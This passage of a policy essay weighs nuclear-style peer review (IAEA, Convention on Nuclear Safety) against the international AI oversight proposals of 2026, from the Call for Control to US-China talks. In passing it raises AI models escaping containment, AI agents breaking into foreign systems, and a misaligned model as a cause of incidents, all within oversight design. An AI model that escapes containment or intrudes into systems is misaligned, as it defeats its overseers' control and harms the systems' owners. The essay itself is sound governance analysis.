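It is not always obvious which government should report, either. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the Zaporizhzhia plant, and that reporting by a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated the plant was not credible. An American AI model may run in data centres in several countries, while the EU regulates its sale in Europe. The United States would be best placed to report on how the developer trained the model, and the EU on how its AI Office supervised it.

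A joint report would probably work best. The home government would answer for its laws, its testing institute and its handling of incidents, and each frontier developer would add a signed annex on its tests and safeguards. The company would answer questions about its annex, and the government would be responsible for making sure it did. A government-led scheme might also be more acceptable to China, which reports under the nuclear treaty but does not belong to the G7.

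The duty to report would need a treaty, such as the convention Singapore has proposed, but the questioning would not. The OECD could ask frontier developers to answer up to 20 written questions a year from governments and other developers, each within 60 days. Small companies could remain exempt, since the extra work might discourage them from filing reports at all.

### Countries without a frontier developer

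Sixty-one parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety have no nuclear plants. They take part because an accident abroad could still affect them, and Article 16 requires those near a foreign plant to prepare and test emergency plans.

Most countries are in a similar position with AI. A country with no frontier developer could report on:

- which foreign models its hospitals, banks and ministries rely on, and how they would cope if access stopped as suddenly as it did in June 2026;
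- how it learns of incidents abroad, and who would respond if an AI agent broke into local systems;
- how well models' safeguards work in its own languages;
- any large AI data centres on its territory, and who is responsible for their security.

Developers would learn from the answers about problems they might not see at home. To write the report, a government would also have to find out which models its public services use. But many parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that have no nuclear plants write no report or ask no questions, perhaps often because they lack staff. The Contracting Parties noted that incomplete participation makes the peer review less effective, and asked the IAEA to continue its training. An AI scheme could offer such countries a short form and let neighbours file together.

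### Polished reports and the written record

Critics of this kind of meeting argue that it rewards governments for presenting themselves well. A country writes its own report, chooses what to emphasise, and belongs to the group that has to agree on its review. Regulators then publicise the praise. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, announced the outcome in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* and described how the country had put forward its own emergency preparedness as a good practice.

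The figures partly support the critics. The groups made 57 suggestions in 2026, fewer than one for each party that presented a report, whereas Britain's 2019 IRRS mission alone produced 43 recommendations and suggestions. The groups named 164 challenges, but many are difficult tasks that a country faces anyway, such as France's run of licence applications. The procedure also misses whatever only a visit would show, as does the grading of AI developers from public documents.

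Defenders can reply that the written questions are harder for a government to control than its presentation. They come from specialists in dozens of countries, many of whom regulate similar reactors, and the answers leave a record. If a government promises an improvement and does nothing, others can quote the promise at the next meeting. The other parties, at least, can also see from the record which 79 questions received no answer.

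Outsiders see less of this questioning. Some governments, including Canada's, have published their answers from earlier meetings, but often only the national reports are public. At the time of the April meeting, only 12 of those reports were on the IAEA's website, though the rest were due to follow 90 days later unless a government objected. The OECD already publishes every company's report in full. If it also published the questions beside the answers, including any questions a company declined to answer, developers would benefit less from vague reports.

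## The international AI bodies proposed in 2026

The OECD publishes what AI companies report to it, but nobody has asked it to review a model or to convene governments when one looks dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, governments and scientists proposed treaties and institutions that might do so. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate that September, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of the proposals are brief political texts with little detail on how a review would work, though two older academic designs are more detailed.

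### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched their appeal on 21 September. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
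- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch. Press reports often counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The 20 states were Finland, Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain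 and France were not on the initial list. Five of the ten members of the institutes' Network were on it, counting the Commission's signature as the EU's.

It is unclear whether the signatories want soft review or something closer to safeguards. The appeal's use of "verification" suggests inspectors, but "mandatory" applies only to tests in protocols that the companies themselves would write. The word "binding" does not appear in the text, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, called it an appeal for binding oversight. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to A News. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb also said he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. He hopes that the United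 States and China will eventually join.

The power to convene states has no counterpart in an IRRS mission, and it would be hard to use, as the case of OpenAI's Astra shows. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after warning that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. In that time, an institution with this power would have had to decide whether the warning counted as crossing a threshold and then bring ministers together. Most of the evidence would have belonged to OpenAI. The signatories set no thresholds and did not say who would decide that a model had crossed one.

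### Singapore's framework convention

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that establishes broad principles and institutions and leaves the details to later agreements. The best-known example, the 1992 climate convention, had no binding targets for cutting emissions until the Kyoto Protocol, which was adopted in 1997 and took effect in 2005.

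Balakrishnan thought the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt to AI development. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He saw the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications networks, as a model for standards and the IAEA as a model for verification, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. He also acknowledged that countries do not trust one another, and proposed starting with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and sharing incident reports across borders. These first steps would be soft even if the treaty later became binding.

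The ITU could supply some of the written standards that a reviewer needs. Its security standards group had 25 projects on AI agents in 2026, up from eight a year earlier. They cover topics such as monitoring an agent's behaviour, keeping auditable records, and suspending an agent. The United States and China belong to the ITU, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at the group's June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or receive its aid. ITU standards, like the IAEA's in most uses, are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

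By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of politicians, urging the General Assembly to open negotiations on Singapore's idea. According to Biometric Update, negotiators would have to decide whether one country must recognise an evaluation carried out in another, and whether the international body would have its own enforcement powers. Soft review could help with the first question, because a government would find it easier to accept a foreign institute's results if its own experts had helped examine how that institute worked.

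### The scientists' letter and the Paris text

In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter that asked for containment standards and a registry of incidents. This request is narrower than the Call for Control, and compliance would be easier to review because a visiting team can check containment without first determining how dangerous the models are. A registry would also let the team check the host's self-assessment against recorded incidents. If a developer reported no escapes but the registry listed three, the reviewers could start by investigating that discrepancy.

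The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, together in an online meeting on 9 November. In the resulting text, developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews (2026). Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

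The directory is the most useful part for soft review because it would put results from several developers in one place. But it could have the same weakness as the Hiroshima reports. If companies choose their own tests and decide which results are sensitive, nobody will be able to compare their entries.

Macron wants more than voluntary disclosure. In a video message two weeks later, he said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the text, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). That would give the text force in a market as large as the EU's. But a company can accept a principle without changing what it does, so regulators would need more specific rules before they could refuse a company access.

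### The UN timetable

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

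Much of what he described at the summit would fit soft review. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he spoke of comparable assessments, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents, and help for countries to test AI in local conditions. He also wanted governments to share near misses, which INES ratings already cover for nuclear plants. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would help small countries run tests themselves and perhaps train reviewers.

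A year is little time to draft a text and consult on it. The IAEA's procedure takes at least 31 months to produce a set of Safety Requirements, although the experts who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter took nine months. A small group could write a usable text on containment and incident reports in nine months, but governments would have few months left for consultation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep up the pressure.

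The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Informal meetings do not adopt resolutions. Britain, which did not sign the Call, may provide another forum. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be prominent when Britain presides over the G20 in 2027. Støre has said that the G7 and G20 could hold more focused discussions than the UN.

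On 24 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. The draft leaves out military uses and warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI. By contrast, 140 countries backed a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in July 2024, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Some governments may have voted against Russia rather than against the text. But a committee this divided over supporting two existing UN processes is unlikely to agree soon on a treaty with inspectors.

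The Security Council will not act in the General Assembly's place. It held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI on 23 September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Latvia's ambassador, who presided over the Council in November, said regulatory frameworks for AI were a matter for the Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

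### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, which have the most advanced models, are holding their own talks. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

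The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure during a test and Washington needed to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But before the leaders' November meeting, it was unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer the call, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

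Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the dialogue closest to soft review, though exchanging methods does not require either side to open its work to criticism. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced this and also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

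### Two academic designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met an international minimum. Countries would enforce the minimum by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to it. The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

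The organisation's assessors would examine how a state regulates an industry, much as an IRRS team does. A country that lost its certificate could lose export markets, a more serious consequence than the embarrassment it may face for ignoring an IRRS recommendation.

The import ban would be hard to apply, because customs officers cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car or write its software. The trade pressure also works best on the more dependent trading partner. The United States, which has no licensing system for frontier models, might well fail the first assessment. Other countries would then have to ban products built with the American models that their own companies use.

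Belfield's design, which uses computing power as a threshold, has a similar structure. Countries would regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would align their rules and monitor them, and a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would deny advanced chips to any country without certified regulation. Chips are a better point of control than finished goods because few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to ASML, the only producer of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

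This too depends on American support. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together in a public-private partnership, which fits a US-led system. China would probably see the chip agreement much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, particularly while the United States restricts chip sales for its own reasons.

| Proposal | What it borrows from the IAEA | Main features of soft review it covers |
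|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Both, without choosing | A shared standard, still to be written; access for evaluators |
| Singapore's convention | Soft first steps, with verification possible later | A shared standard |
| Scientists' letter | Mostly soft review | A shared standard, for containment |
| Paris text | Soft review | Part of a self-assessment, in the disclosure of known risks; partial publication |
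| Trager and colleagues | Both: a review of regulators with binding consequences | A shared standard; a verdict against it |
| Belfield | Both, with more weight on binding controls | A shared standard; a verdict against it |

Almost all the proposals include a standard, but they cover the routine parts of a review in the least detail. The Call, for instance, contains nothing on self-assessment, action plans or return visits. These would be easy to add, because governments could copy them from the IRRS guidelines without reopening the argument over what the standard should prevent.

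### What binding inspection could achieve

Wasil's Lawfare article on whether the world wants an "IAEA for AI" points out the limits of IAEA enforcement. The agency can find and report a breach but depends on the Security Council and individual states for serious action. It reported North Korea's breaches to the Council, but North Korea then announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

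This problem would be worse for an AI agency. The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, can both veto Security Council decisions, so an agency that relied on the Council could not punish either country. The trade measures proposed by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues avoid the veto, but it is unclear who would impose them on the United States.

Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian specialist in arms control, doubts that anyone can control the spread of AI. Open models support his view, since no inspector can collect every copy. Inspectors might have more success with the training of new frontier models, which still takes thousands of scarce chips in large data centres. His doubt is a weaker objection to soft review, which aims only to improve the conduct of willing developers and governments. But even if every review went perfectly, someone could still seriously misuse a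 model that nobody had reviewed.

### Starting with willing states

The signatories of the Call could begin without waiting for a treaty. The five Network members among them could review one another's institutes, and all 20 states could examine how well their governments would handle an AI incident. They could publish the reports and invite others to join. China joined the IAEA in 1984, 27 years after it began work, so a body can start without a major power and have it join later.

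One objection is that such a body would review very little. The Canadian company Cohere is based in a signatory country, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese, and neither the United States nor China is a signatory. The IAEA is a weaker precedent here because the United States and the Soviet Union were both members from the start. A nuclear agency made up only of countries without reactors would have had little to inspect and few experts to send.

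American developers might agree to reviews that their government would not request. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris text, and both already admit outside evaluators. But the White House reportedly asked in September that models be withheld from British testers, so the developers' consent might not be enough. A body of willing states should therefore start with work that needs no foreign permission, such as reviews of institutes, tests of open models and rules for public purchasing. It could reasonably call this work preparation, but not oversight of frontier AI.

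### Should soft review come first?

Critics worry that soft peer review would give governments and companies a reason to put off stronger rules. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected to the Call on similar grounds. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws. The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives this worry some support. Its parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration in 2015 when they could not agree on Switzerland's proposed amendment, and they have not amended the treaty since.

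But soft review can delay a binding agreement only if governments would otherwise have made one, and none is close while Kratsios warns against global governance and the Assembly is divided. Governments also haven't agreed on how to tell when a model has become too dangerous, so a treaty written now might make a poor threshold legally binding. Negotiators would learn from reviews of containment and testing which rules developers can follow and which need better definitions.

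Aviation shows that voluntary reviews can become compulsory quickly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the models for the design by Trager and colleagues, began voluntary and confidential assessments of national aviation regulators in 1996 and made them mandatory in 1999. But governments already had a commercial reason to accept a common system, because the United States had been assessing foreign regulators since 1992 and restricting flights by airlines from countries that fell short. IAEA reviews of nuclear regulators never had that kind of pressure and are still voluntary outside the EU. For AI, the pressure would have to come from large markets, as Macron has suggested, or from big public buyers.

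Governments can adopt some binding duties without waiting for reviews. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, they adopted a treaty that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They could agree so quickly because the duty was narrow and no state had to accept inspectors. A similar treaty could require governments to report AI agents that break into systems abroad. It would serve the purposes of the scientists' registry and the US-China channel, and nobody would have to decide whether a misaligned model or a badly built sandbox was the cause.

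Soft review of containment should come next, starting with willing states in 2027. To reduce the risk of delay, governments could set a date in the founding text, perhaps three years later, when members must vote on making the reviews compulsory. They could also state that a review does not excuse a company from any existing law, which would meet part of Spielkamp's objection. Members might still vote no or postpone the vote, but by then they would have several years of published findings to argue from, and each government would have to refuse on the record.
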